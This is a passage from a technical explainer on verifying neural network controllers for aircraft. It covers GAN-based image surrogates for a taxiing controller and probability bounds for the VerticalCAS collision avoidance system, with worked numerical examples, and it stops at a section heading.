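# Probabilistic safety guarantees for image-based neural network controllers, and the use of generative models to verify them

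## Image-based controllers and the kinds of guarantee they can have

An image-based controller is a neural network that turns camera images into commands for a vehicle, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers have trained such networks to taxi aircraft, keep cars in lane and fly drones. Formally verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the vehicle stays out of a given set of dangerous situations. As Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, simulation and field tests work on full-scale systems but don't provide such a proof. The main obstacle to a proof is that it has to cover every input the network might receive, and nobody can specify the set of images a camera might deliver.

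Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer proposed a way around this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained a second network to produce images for each position of the vehicle, replaced the camera with it, and applied existing proof tools to the two networks together. Other groups have since extended the idea to emergency braking and lane following. Some of their proofs hold for every image the second network can produce, while others bound a probability, and the papers differ in what that probability is taken over.

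### The closed loop

The 2021 example was an aircraft taxiing along a runway, guided by a camera on its wing. Its state s consists of the crosstrack position p, the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. Each image is cropped, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. A neural network estimates p and θ from those 128 grey values. A fixed control law then sets the steering angle φ, in degrees, to −0.74 times the estimated position minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. The network and the control law together form the controller C. In other systems, a single network maps pixels directly to the motor command, and C is that network.

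Steering changes the heading, the heading changes the position, and from its new position the camera takes a different image. One round of this closed loop is

s′ = f(s, C(h(s, w)))

where s is the state now and s′ the state one step later. The camera h maps the state and the surroundings w to an image, the controller maps the image to an action, and the dynamics f give the next state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write f out for the taxiing aircraft. It rolls at 5 metres per second, so in a step of 0.05 seconds p changes by 0.25 sin θ metres and θ changes by 0.05 tan φ radians. The aircraft has left the runway once p exceeds 10 metres on either side.

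The variable w represents everything that changes the image without changing the state, such as lighting and weather. It also includes the distance the aircraft has rolled along the runway, because p and θ don't describe that distance.

Engineers know f from physics and C from the network's weights, but they have no formula for h. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) also treat the dynamics as known and the camera as unknown. They argue that established models predict the motion of many vehicles, whereas models of how a scene turns into an image are far more complex and less reliable.

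The loop matters because a series of individually good decisions can still lead to an unsafe outcome. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, distinguishes open-loop properties, which concern one decision, from closed-loop properties, which concern the outcome of many. For example, "right of the centreline, steer left" is an open-loop property. A controller could obey it on every image and still steer so hard that the aircraft crosses the runway and goes off the far side. Proving the closed-loop property that the aircraft never leaves the runway requires following the state through the dynamics step by step.

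### What a verifier computes

A test run feeds the controller one image at a time. A verifier is software that takes a whole set of inputs, such as all those whose coordinates lie between given limits, and computes bounds that contain the network's output for every input in the set. The bounds are sound, meaning they may be too wide but never too narrow. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) surveys verification algorithms, which draw on reachability analysis, optimisation and search.

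Much of a network is easy to bound because its layers only multiply and add. The hard part is the nonlinear units between them, most often ReLUs, which output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a verifier has established that x lies between −1 and 2. Over that range, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line that lies between two straight lines, 0 and 2(x + 1)/3, which the verifier can use as lower and upper bounds. Straight-line bounds are easy to pass through the next layer, so the verifier can carry them from one end of the network to the other. However, these bounds are loose. At x = 0, the true output is 0, but the upper bound is 2/3. Tighter bounds require more computation. A verifier can encode each ReLU exactly with a yes-or-no variable, or it can split the input set and bound each piece separately.

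Researchers analyze the closed loop through its reachable set, which is the set of all states the loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that computing this set exactly is typically intractable. Researchers therefore compute an overapproximation, a set with a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may also contain other states.

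An example with invented numbers shows what the extra part looks like. The aircraft starts between 6.0 and 6.2 metres right of the centreline, with its nose pointing 0 to 1 degree to the right. With perfect estimates, the control law would steer between 4.4 and 5.0 degrees to the left. Because real estimates contain errors, the verifier returns a wider range, say 2 to 8 degrees. The benchmark holds each steering angle for one second, after which the dynamics put the position between about 5.7 and 6.2 metres and the heading between 1 and 8 degrees to the left. The resulting box is well inside the runway but larger than it needs to be. No run ends in its corner at 6.2 metres and 8 degrees left, because an aircraft that turned so sharply would have moved closer to the centreline by then.

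Overapproximation can therefore prove that a system is safe but not that it is unsafe. If the whole box lies within 10 metres, so does every reachable state. If part of the box lies beyond 10 metres, that part may contain no reachable states, like that corner, so the result is inconclusive. The overestimate also accumulates, since each step starts from the previous step's box.

To limit overapproximation error, researchers divide the state space into a grid of small cells and analyse each cell as a unit. Akinwande and colleagues label a cell verified if its overapproximation meets the safety specification, falsified if simulation finds an unsafe run, and unresolved otherwise. Finer grids leave fewer cells unresolved, but halving the cell width in both p and θ quadruples the number of cells.

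### Why a set of images is hard to specify

All of this requires a set of inputs to start from. That set is a rectangle for a controller that receives p and θ directly, but it has no such simple description for one that receives images. Even 8 by 16 pixels with 256 grey levels allow about 10³⁰⁸ different images, nearly all of them noise that no runway camera would produce. The controller may well steer off the runway on some of these, but those failures would have no bearing on the aircraft's safety.

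A common shortcut is to start from one real image and include every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. This set, called a ball, represents sensor noise fairly well but most other changes in a camera's view poorly. Estornell and colleagues observe that a slight tilt can change every pixel. A ball large enough to include the tilted view is too large to support any guarantee. If a cloud darkens the whole scene by a fifth of the grey scale, ε has to be at least a fifth. Because each pixel can vary separately, the ball then also includes images in which the painted centreline fades into the tarmac. Skid marks change only a few pixels, but by a large amount, so they also require a larger ε for the entire image.

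One remedy is to describe the camera and scene geometrically. Mitra and colleagues report on a method that models a pinhole camera and a scene made of triangles, and computes the images visible from a set of positions. Scenes with up to 800 triangle edges already took about an hour. Estornell and colleagues move each object in the image by its own rotation or shift and bound every pixel of the result. They demonstrate this on simulated benchmark tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Both methods yield true outer bounds on the images their models can produce. Estornell and colleagues object to the generative approach because a learned model may not yield such bounds. The generative approach is appealing for scenes that nobody has described geometrically, such as a worn runway in changing weather.

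### Image generators

A generative model is a network trained on examples to produce new data resembling them. An image generator g takes a state s and a few latent variables z and outputs an image g(s, z). The latent variables account for the differences between images taken in the same state. They need not correspond to anything nameable, and in many generators one latent variable may alter brightness, runway markings and blur at once. Akinwande and colleagues instead train a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, so a range of latent values represents a known range of conditions.

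Much of this work uses a conditional generative adversarial network, a design that Mirza and Osindero published in 2014. Its training involves two networks. The generator produces images. The discriminator D receives an image together with a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real one from that state. In the standard formulation, training alternates between them. One step adjusts D to raise

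E[log D(o, s)] + E[log(1 − D(g(s, z), s))]

where o is a real image, s its recorded state, z a random draw of the latent variables and E an average. The next step adjusts g to lower the second term, that is, to produce images that D scores as real. Both networks receive s, and this is what "conditional" refers to. A crisp picture of the runway from the wrong position should earn a low score, so the generator has to match the geometry as well as the look. In practice, a generator can still do well in training while it omits some kinds of image altogether. Its coverage, the extent to which real images lie on or near the set of images it can produce, needs a separate check.

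Putting g in the place of h gives the surrogate system

s′ = f(s, C(g(s, z)))

The generator's output has the same form as the controller's input, so the generator's last layer can connect directly to the controller's first, making the combination C(g(s, z)) an ordinary neural network. For the taxiing aircraft, this network has four inputs (p, θ and two latent variables) instead of the controller's 128, and the image is an internal layer. A verifier can then work on a box of states and latent values, as it would for a controller without a camera. Katz and colleagues used existing tools in this way to prove that, for the images their generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway.

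Such a proof applies to the surrogate system, and how much it carries over to the real one depends on the generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that the controller only has to act on the generated image much as it would on the real one, because the camera affects the rest of the loop only through the controller's action. The images therefore don't have to agree pixel by pixel. Akinwande and colleagues instead fit their generator to the images alone. Matching the controller's actions is easier and closer to what safety depends on, but engineers who retrain the controller would have to check the match again.

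### Worst case and probability

There are two ways to treat the generator's latent variables. Under a worst-case guarantee, the aircraft stays on the runway for T steps for every permitted starting state and every sequence of latent values in a set Z. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the aircraft stays on the runway for T steps with probability at least p if the latent values follow a distribution q.

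A worst-case guarantee needs no distribution over the latent variable z, but it is harder to obtain because a single value of z that produces a bizarre image can defeat the proof, even if that value would almost never occur. A probabilistic guarantee tolerates rare failures but is only as meaningful as q, the distribution assumed for z. Whoever trains the generator typically chooses a uniform or Gaussian q for convenience, and sampling z uniformly won't necessarily produce fog as often as it occurs at a particular airport.

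Latent values are only one possible source of randomness. Probability can enter a guarantee in four places:

- The dynamics. A gust turns the aircraft's nose by a random angle at each step, and the guarantee bounds the chance that gusts push it off the runway.
- The starting state. The aircraft turns onto the runway at a random position and heading, and at least 95 in 100 such starts lead to a safe run.
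- The image. In a given state the surroundings vary at random, and at most 1 in 100 of the resulting images makes the controller steer the wrong way.
- The sample used for testing. Engineers check 1,000 randomly drawn starting states and derive a bound from the results, and at most 1 in 100 such draws would produce a false bound.

The confidence level describes the strength of the evidence from the test sample, not the behavior of the aircraft. Ma and colleagues use a bound that includes both a probability and a confidence level. If 970 of 1,000 sampled starting states pass verification, their formula gives a probability of at least 91.8% that a new starting state is safe, with 99% confidence. The probability is taken over starting states, and the confidence over repeated draws of the 1,000 samples. They call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it still covers the worst case for images.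 Each of the 970 starting states has to be safe for all latent values.

The labels "probabilistic" and "non-probabilistic" can therefore be misleading. Mitra and colleagues list verification with generative adversarial networks under non-probabilistic guarantees because the proofs cover all latent values in a set, even though the generator models random variation. They classify a method with no generator as probabilistic because it measures how often a perception network misreads the aircraft's position on a test set and uses those frequencies as probabilities in a model of the control loop.

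A probabilistic guarantee must also account for how each image relates to the next. Suppose the controller errs on 1 in 100 images, and the aircraft takes a new image every second for 16 seconds. If the images are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 15%, and the chance of five in a row is about one in a billion. If the errors instead come from a condition that lasts the whole run, such as a wet runway, both chances are 1%. An analysis that assumes independence may therefore exaggerate the danger from a single error and miss nearly all of the danger from a lasting one. Worst-case analysis avoids this problem. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, let the latent variables take any permitted value at every step, which includes every run in which they stay the same.

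## Aircraft collision avoidance: bounding the probability of an accident

An aircraft collision avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The controller here reads altitudes and climb rates directly, so verifying it does not require specifying which images it might see. The motion of the two aircraft is still uncertain, because pilots may respond late, weakly or in the wrong direction. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound on the probability that such a controller lets two aircraft come dangerously close. The only random quantities in the analysis are the accelerations of the two aircraft in each second of the encounter.

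The example is loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their decisions in a large numeric table. For each state, the table holds a score for every advisory (an instruction such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more"), and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. Certified avionics hardware has limited memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the table. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents VerticalCAS, an open-source imitation of the version that gives vertical advisories, and uses neural networks to compress its table from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. The networks gave the same advisory as the table only 94.9% of the time, so evidence that the table is safe doesn't show that the networks are safe.

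### The trouble with a yes-or-no answer

Julian and Kochenderfer began with a worst-case analysis intended to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. They divided the state space into 653,600 cells and used the verifier Reluval to find which advisories the networks could issue in each one. They then followed the reachable cells, second by second, through the 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

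Such an analysis needs limits on how the aircraft can accelerate. Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, stays in level flight, and that the pilot's acceleration can differ from a nominal value by up to δ in either direction. After an advisory to descend, for example, the nominal value was 12.2 ft/s² downwards. The proof succeeded up to δ = 5 ft/s², where the guaranteed vertical separation fell to 101 feet at the moment the aircraft lost horizontal separation. At δ = 6 ft/s², the guaranteed separation was only 12 feet, and the proof failed.

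That failure doesn't tell an engineer how dangerous the system is. A reachable set includes every state that some permitted sequence of accelerations leads to, which Julian and Kochenderfer describe as "with any probability, no matter how small". Katz and colleagues object to this. As the limits on acceleration become more realistic, some sequence that ends in an accident probably exists, and the analysis then marks the whole system as unsafe, however unlikely that sequence is. For example, if a pilot has a one in five chance of accelerating the wrong way each second, independently of the other seconds, the chance of ten wrong seconds in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, but a reachability analysis treats that sequence the same as an ordinary response.

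Engineers can restore the proof by narrowing the limits, but then it doesn't cover pilots who exceed them. The model behind the VerticalCAS table lets an aircraft with no advisory to follow accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction. The worst-case proof started from a limit of 3 ft/s², which rose to 8 ft/s² at δ = 5.

A yes-or-no analysis can still expose weaknesses. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a pilot delay of up to three seconds, accidents became reachable even at δ = 0. The networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory. Preventing a second reversal made those accidents unreachable. But the analysis couldn't show how often the original networks would have caused an accident.

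### Computing probabilities over cells

Katz and colleagues describe the closed loop as a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For a finite list of states, a standard technique called model checking gives the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe set B. Every state in B has probability 1. For every other state s,

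Pr(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) Pr(s′)

where π(s) is the action the controller takes in s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The computation starts with 1 for the states in B and 0 for all others, then applies the equation to every state again and again. After k rounds, each value is the probability of reaching B within k steps.

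A neural network accepts a continuous range of states, so nobody can list them all. Katz and colleagues use cells instead, building on the method that Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, had developed for worst-case analysis. For each cell c, a verifier determines the set A_c of actions that the network might take somewhere in the cell. The dynamics must give each action a finite number of possible outcomes, where outcome i has probability p_i. Starting from anywhere in c, outcome i leads to some region of the state space, and C′_i is the set of cells that overlap this region. The bound for the cell is then

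Pr(c) = max over a in A_c of [ Σ p_i × (max over c′ in C′_i of Pr(c′)) ]

with the sum running over the outcomes i of action a. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe set gets the value 1, even if only its corner is unsafe.

This is an upper bound by induction on the number of steps. The starting values are correct upper bounds for zero steps. Suppose the current cell values are upper bounds, and take any state s in the cell. Because the verifier is sound, A_c contains the action the network takes at s, so the outer maximum is at least as large as the sum for that action. Outcome i then moves s to a state in one of the cells in C′_i, so the inner maximum is at least as large as the true probability from that new state. The sum is therefore at least as large as the true probability from s, and each round extends the bound by one step.

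The formula uses the worst position in each cell because an average over positions could understate the risk. Suppose the network moves up in 90% of a cell and right in the other 10%. Weighting the two actions by area would give the risk for a randomly chosen point in the cell, but a vehicle that starts in the smaller part moves right every time. The formula can still average over the outcomes of each action, because the dynamics give probabilities for those but not for the vehicle's position in the cell.

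### One update by hand

Katz and colleagues explain the method with a slippery world, a square with a pit in the middle and a goal in the upper right corner. The pit is the unsafe set. An agent tries to reach the goal by moving up, down, left or right. It moves one unit in the intended direction with probability 70% and one unit in each of the other three directions with probability 10%.

For example, the verifier might find two possible actions, up and right, in a cell to the left of the pit. The cell values below are invented.

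| Direction of movement | Values of the cells it can reach | Worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Right | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Down | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Left | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the agent tries to move up, the bound is

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.185

If it tries to move right, the 70% applies to the more dangerous side:

0.7 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.305

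The cell's new value is the larger of the two, 0.305. In the next round, this value enters the calculation for every cell from which the agent can reach this one.

The bound may be far above the risk of a particular state in the cell. For example, at a state where the network moves up and each of the four movements leads to the lower of the two values in its row, the bound would be 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.047, less than a sixth of the value for the whole cell.

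Part of this gap arises because the verifier lists two actions and the formula uses the worse one everywhere in the cell. Katz and colleagues call this policy overapproximation error. The rest, which they call worst-case transition error, arises because the formula takes the worst next cell separately for each outcome. One point may give the worst result after a move up and another after a move right, so the calculation may not match any single state. Smaller cells reduce both errors, but the errors carry over from one round to the next, as if someone could shift the agent to the worst point of its cell before every move.

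### Splitting cells where it matters

A uniformly fine grid would need too many cells. Julian and Kochenderfer's worst-case analysis needed 52.5 million verifier queries even with the intruder's vertical rate removed from the state. Katz and colleagues therefore adapt the cell sizes to the controller's actions, in a procedure they call adaptive verification. It starts with a single cell covering the whole input space. The verifier lists the actions possible in that cell. If more than one action is possible and the cell is above a minimum size, the procedure splits the cell and repeats the check on each part. The resulting grid has large cells where the network takes the same action over a wide area and small cells along the boundaries between actions.

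The procedure avoids many calls to the verifier by first running the network at the corners of each cell, which takes very little time. If two corners give different actions, the cell contains more than one action, so the procedure can split it without calling the verifier. It splits the cell only along dimensions in which the action changes between adjacent corners. If all the corners give the same action, the verifier still has to check the cell, because a small region inside it could have a different action.

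For the full collision avoidance problem, this version took 656 seconds. Splitting every cell along all its dimensions took 2,500 seconds, and Katz and colleagues estimated that a uniform grid at the minimum cell size would take 16,000 seconds.

Adaptive verification deals with cells that contain several actions, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case transition error. A large cell in which the network always advises the pilot to descend may still lead to both safe and dangerous cells. Katz and colleagues therefore keep splitting cells while they compute the probabilities. For each outcome, their algorithm takes the difference between the highest and lowest values among the cells that outcome can reach. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, the algorithm splits the cell. In the slippery-world example, the largest difference is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, for movement to the right. A second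 test takes the difference between the bounds for the possible actions, here 0.305 − 0.185 = 0.12. If that difference exceeds its own threshold, the algorithm splits the cell and runs the verifier on the parts.

These tests concentrate grid refinement where it can lower the bound. If all the cells that an aircraft can reach have values near zero, a finer grid there would make little difference to the bound.

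### The collision avoidance experiment

The state in VerticalCAS consists of the intruder's altitude h relative to the pilot's own aircraft, the vertical rates v₀ of the own aircraft and v₁ of the intruder, the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. The relative altitude ranges over 8,000 feet in either direction, the vertical rates over 100 feet per second in either direction, and τ from 0 to 40 seconds. With b₀ and b₁ for the vertical accelerations, the dynamics over one second are

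h′ = h + v₁ + ½b₁ − v₀ − ½b₀

v₀′ = v₀ + b₀, v₁′ = v₁ + b₁, τ′ = τ − 1

The intruder accelerates at g/8 upwards, g/8 downwards or not at all, each with probability one third, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The own aircraft's acceleration depends on the previous advisory rather than the current one, to represent a short delay in the response. After an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, it accelerates downwards at g/3 with probability 0.5 and at g/2 with probability 0.3. With probability 0.2, it accelerates upwards at g/3, against the advisory. Each aircraft has three possible accelerations, so there are nine possible outcomes each second.

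Nine networks issue the advisories, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has four inputs, five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs, and nine outputs, one to score each available advisory. The verifier was Reluval. The unsafe set consists of all states with τ = 0 and a vertical distance below 100 feet.

Katz and colleagues first tested the method on a reduced problem in which the intruder descends at a fixed 90 feet per second. They chose this rate because overapproximation errors had been largest at high vertical rates in early experiments. In the table below, "transition" is the spread of values among the cells that one outcome can reach, and "action" is the difference between the bounds for the possible actions. The last column gives the highest bound for any cell 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

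| Splitting during the computation | Cells | Time | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, adaptive verification only | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Transition difference above 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Transition difference above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Transition difference above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Transition or action difference above 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

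The networks and dynamics are the same in every row, so the bound of 1.0 in the first row comes from the coarse grid and gives no information about the controller. Worst-case transitions account for nearly all of the error, since the action test lowered the bound only from 0.0305 to 0.0268, and it took four times as long. Katz and colleagues suggest that adaptive verification had already dealt with most of the cells that contain several actions. A uniform grid at the minimum cell size would have needed 236 million cells, about twenty times as many as the finest grid in the table.

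For the full problem, with a variable intruder rate, the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Katz and colleagues gradually raised the threshold for the action test to save time, and they report cell counts only for the reduced problem. When both aircraft start in level flight with no advisory in force, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0473. The highest bound for any starting state, 0.0605, occurs when both aircraft are descending steeply, with the intruder about 660 feet below.

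For every starting state at τ = 40, this result bounds the proportion of encounters that end in a near mid-air collision when the accelerations follow the assumed distribution. This proportion is not an accident rate per flight. The bound is worst-case over starting states, so it requires no assumption about which encounters are common.

A bound of six in a hundred is high for a safety system, but some of it comes from overapproximation, which Katz and colleagues expect more computing power to reduce. They also compared their bounds with estimates from 1,000 simulated encounters at various starting states, and with probabilities they computed for the original table. In the level-flight case, their bound was never below either estimate and stayed close to both. The results for the table were only slightly lower than those for the networks. This suggests that much of the remaining risk comes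 from the assumed pilot behavior and the table itself, and that replacing the table with networks adds little. Neither comparison is a proof, because simulations cover only some possible encounters and the table calculation interpolates between entries.

The bound applies only to encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An intruder that appears later leaves less time to react. The unsafe set also covers only the moment when τ reaches 0, but two aircraft flying in the same direction at the same speed could remain horizontally close long afterwards. In their worst-case analysis, Julian and Kochenderfer continued past τ = 0 until the reachable set stopped changing, 29 seconds later, and so proved safety for all later times.

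### Known dynamics and exact observation

The probabilistic guarantee and the worst-case proof cover different pilot responses, so neither implies the other. The probability calculation assumes a known distribution over finitely many accelerations. After an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, it allows only three values, but a real pilot might accelerate downwards at 0.4 g, which is not one of them. The worst-case proof covers every acceleration within its limits, which for the same advisory are 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s² downwards at δ = 5. Those limits exclude a pilot who climbs instead, a response that has a 20% chance in the probabilistic model.

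Other methods can handle continuous noise. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, study systems in which a neural network predicts the next state and Gaussian noise perturbs it. They look for a function of the state that is never negative, is at most η on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe states, and rises on average by no more than β per step. If they find one, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). If η = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the system stays safe for 40 steps with probability at least 95%. This approach doesn't require tracking the system step by step, but it depends on finding a suitable function.

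The Markov assumption, like the assumption that image errors are independent, leaves out causes that persist, because the model draws new accelerations every second. If one pilot in a thousand misheard the advisory and kept climbing, ten wrong seconds in a row would be about ten thousand times as likely as under the model. That would make little difference to a bound of 6%, but it would invalidate a bound of one in a million. Engineers could add the pilot's misunderstanding to the state as another variable, but that would require more cells.

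Finally, the analysis assumes that the controller observes the state exactly. If a faulty altitude reading places the state in the wrong cell, the network may take an action that the verifier did not list for the true cell. Julian and Kochenderfer examined this problem in HorizontalCAS, a related system that advises turns. They enlarged each cell by up to 5% of the distance to the intruder before running the verifier, so that the list of actions included those triggered by a misread position. The verifier took about a hundred times as long, and the safety proof failed because many of the enlarged cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn. The same enlargement would keep the probabilistic bound valid for sensor errors of limited size, but the longer lists of actions would loosen the bound.

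A camera-based controller can't rely on this remedy, because its input is an image, not a slightly inaccurate copy of the state. The corner shortcut is also impossible, because a cell with 128 pixels has about 3 × 10³⁸ corners, compared with 16 for a cell with four inputs. For the taxiing aircraft, Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer therefore kept the cells in the space of positions and headings, but left out the probabilities.

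## Aircraft taxiing: replacing the camera with an image generator

The collision avoidance analysis relied on a controller that reads the state directly. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer connected an image generator to the input of the taxiing aircraft's controller, so that the combined network also takes the state as input. They then tried to prove that the aircraft in this surrogate system stays on the runway and ends up near the centreline. Both results are worst-case guarantees that cover every image the generator can produce from a fixed box of latent values, and they do not give a probability of failure.

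### From a simulated runway to 128 pixels

The images come from X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had already used in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* to simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at Grant County International Airport. A camera on the right wing took one image per second. To shrink each image, they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the rest to greyscale and divided it into 128 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For each square they kept only the average of its 16 brightest pixels. This preserves the full brightness of a painted line one pixel wide, which fills 16 of the 256 pixels in a square it crosses and would nearly vanish if all 256 were averaged.

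Finally, they shifted all 128 values by the same amount so that their mean was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a cloud darkens every pixel equally, this step cancels the change before it reaches the controller. Their controller was a network with only 32 ReLUs. In 400 simulated runs under four cloud conditions, it brought the aircraft to an average of 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds. The largest distance was 1.02 metres.

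Katz and colleagues kept the 8-by-16-pixel format and collected 10,000 images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Each image is labelled with the aircraft's crosstrack position p and heading error θ. The labels omit the distance along the runway, so two images with the same label may differ. For example, one may show a painted centreline dash and the other the gap between two dashes. The generator has two latent variables to account for all such differences.

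At 5 metres per second, the aircraft crosses the 200 metres in 40 seconds. In the surrogate system, the runway never ends and always looks like some part of that stretch, to the extent that the generator has learned its appearance.

### A generator small enough to verify

Katz and colleagues first trained a deep convolutional GAN (DCGAN). Its generator builds an image in stages, with layers that slide small filters across the picture. Such networks produce realistic images but take a lot of computation to verify, because the bounds loosen at every layer of ReLUs. The analysis also requires the lowest and highest steering angles for each of 16,384 cells. This takes 32,768 searches, and each may run the verifier many times.

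They therefore wanted a small, fully connected ReLU network. When they trained one against a discriminator in the usual way, it suffered from mode collapse, meaning it produced only a few types of image. A discriminator evaluates images one at a time, so a generator can score well by producing a few convincing images and ignoring its latent variables. Verifying a controller against a collapsed generator would be easy because the images would vary so little, but the proof would have little bearing on a real camera.

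Distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one, solved this problem. Katz and colleagues drew random states s and latent values z, computed the DCGAN's image G(s, z) for each pair, and adjusted the small network g to reduce the average difference between g(s, z) and G(s, z). Each pair has one correct image, so if the small network ignored z, it would produce the same image for every latent value for a given state and get most of them wrong. The DCGAN can also supply as many training images as needed, far more than the original 10,000.

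The small network doesn't have to copy the DCGAN exactly for the proof to be sound. The verifier analyses the small network, so the guarantee covers the images that this network produces. Copying errors matter if they make the images less like real ones, so a check of the generator against real images should use the small network too.

### Earlier proofs about single images

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, had already connected a generator to a perception network and verified the combination. Their perception network estimated a car's distance from a lane marker. The generator, trained on 10,000 images from a driving simulator, drew a 16 by 16 pixel image of the marker for each distance and yaw angle. They divided the distances and angles into 400 cells and used a solver to check, for each cell, whether the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the true distance.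 In 208 hours, the solver proved this for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no conclusion in 126.

In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a latent variable that controlled the width of a break in the painted line. Although they relaxed the tolerance to 0.5 metres, the solver verified only 89 of 242 cells. They note that these proofs hold only relative to the generator, which is also true of the taxiing results.

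Serrano and colleagues included no dynamics in their analysis, so they proved an open-loop property, which doesn't show whether an error of half a metre is dangerous. If the taxiing controller always estimated the aircraft's position half a metre too far to the right, the aircraft would settle half a metre to the left of the centreline. For an aircraft already close to the edge, the same error in one image could be enough to take it over.

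### Bounding the steering angle

The control law φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂ is linear in the network's estimates p̂ and θ̂, so it can serve as the last layer of the network that combines generator and controller. This gives tighter bounds on φ than bounding the two estimates separately. Suppose p̂ ranges from 4 to 6 metres and θ̂ from −2 to 2 degrees. Bounding them separately allows every combination, so φ ranges from −5.3 to −2.1 degrees. But if the network always gives a low heading when it gives a high position, the two errors largely cancel, and φ stays between −3.8 and −3.6 degrees.

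Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 128 by 128 cells. Cai, Fan and Bak, who later reran the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the grid's limits as ±11 metres and ±30 degrees, so each cell covers about 17 centimetres of position and just under half a degree of heading.

For each cell, the analysis must find the lowest and highest steering angles over all states in the cell and all latent values in the box. Katz and colleagues used branch and bound, a search that repeatedly splits the input set and discards the parts that cannot contain the answer. They computed the bounds with DeepZ, a verifier that encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope (a symmetric shape with flat sides).

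An example with invented numbers shows how the search for the highest angle works. DeepZ first computes an upper bound on φ of −1 degree over the whole set. The highest value from running the network at a few sample points is −3.1 degrees, so the maximum lies between the two. The search splits the set in half, and DeepZ computes upper bounds of −3.3 degrees for one half and −2 degrees for the other. The first half can't contain the maximum, since a sample has already reached −3.1, so the search drops it and splits the second half again. It stops when the remaining upper bound is close to the best sample, for example at −3.0 degrees. The analysis then uses −3.0 instead of −3.1 as the top of the range it passes on, so that the range contains every angle the network can produce in that cell.

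### From one cell to the next

The next task is to find the cells the aircraft could be in one second later, when the controller receives its next image. Under the aircraft's dynamics, increasing p, θ or φ within the range of the grid never decreases the next position or heading. The highest values of p, θ and φ therefore give the highest next position and heading, and the lowest values give the lowest.

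One cell covers positions between 4.98 and 5.16 metres right of the centreline and headings between 0 and 0.47 degrees to the right. If the search gives steering angles between 3 and 6 degrees to the left, then a second later the aircraft will be between 4.73 and 5.07 metres from the centreline, with a heading between 2.5 and 6.0 degrees to the left. These ranges overlap three columns and eight rows of the grid, so the cell has 24 possible next cells.

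Some of these are probably unreachable, because the box combines extreme positions and headings that may not occur together. The method also counts a whole cell as reachable even if the box touches only a corner of it. In the rerun by Cai and colleagues, a single cell led to 18 cells after one step and 55 after two, and their tighter analysis reduced the 55 to 25.

### Staying on the runway

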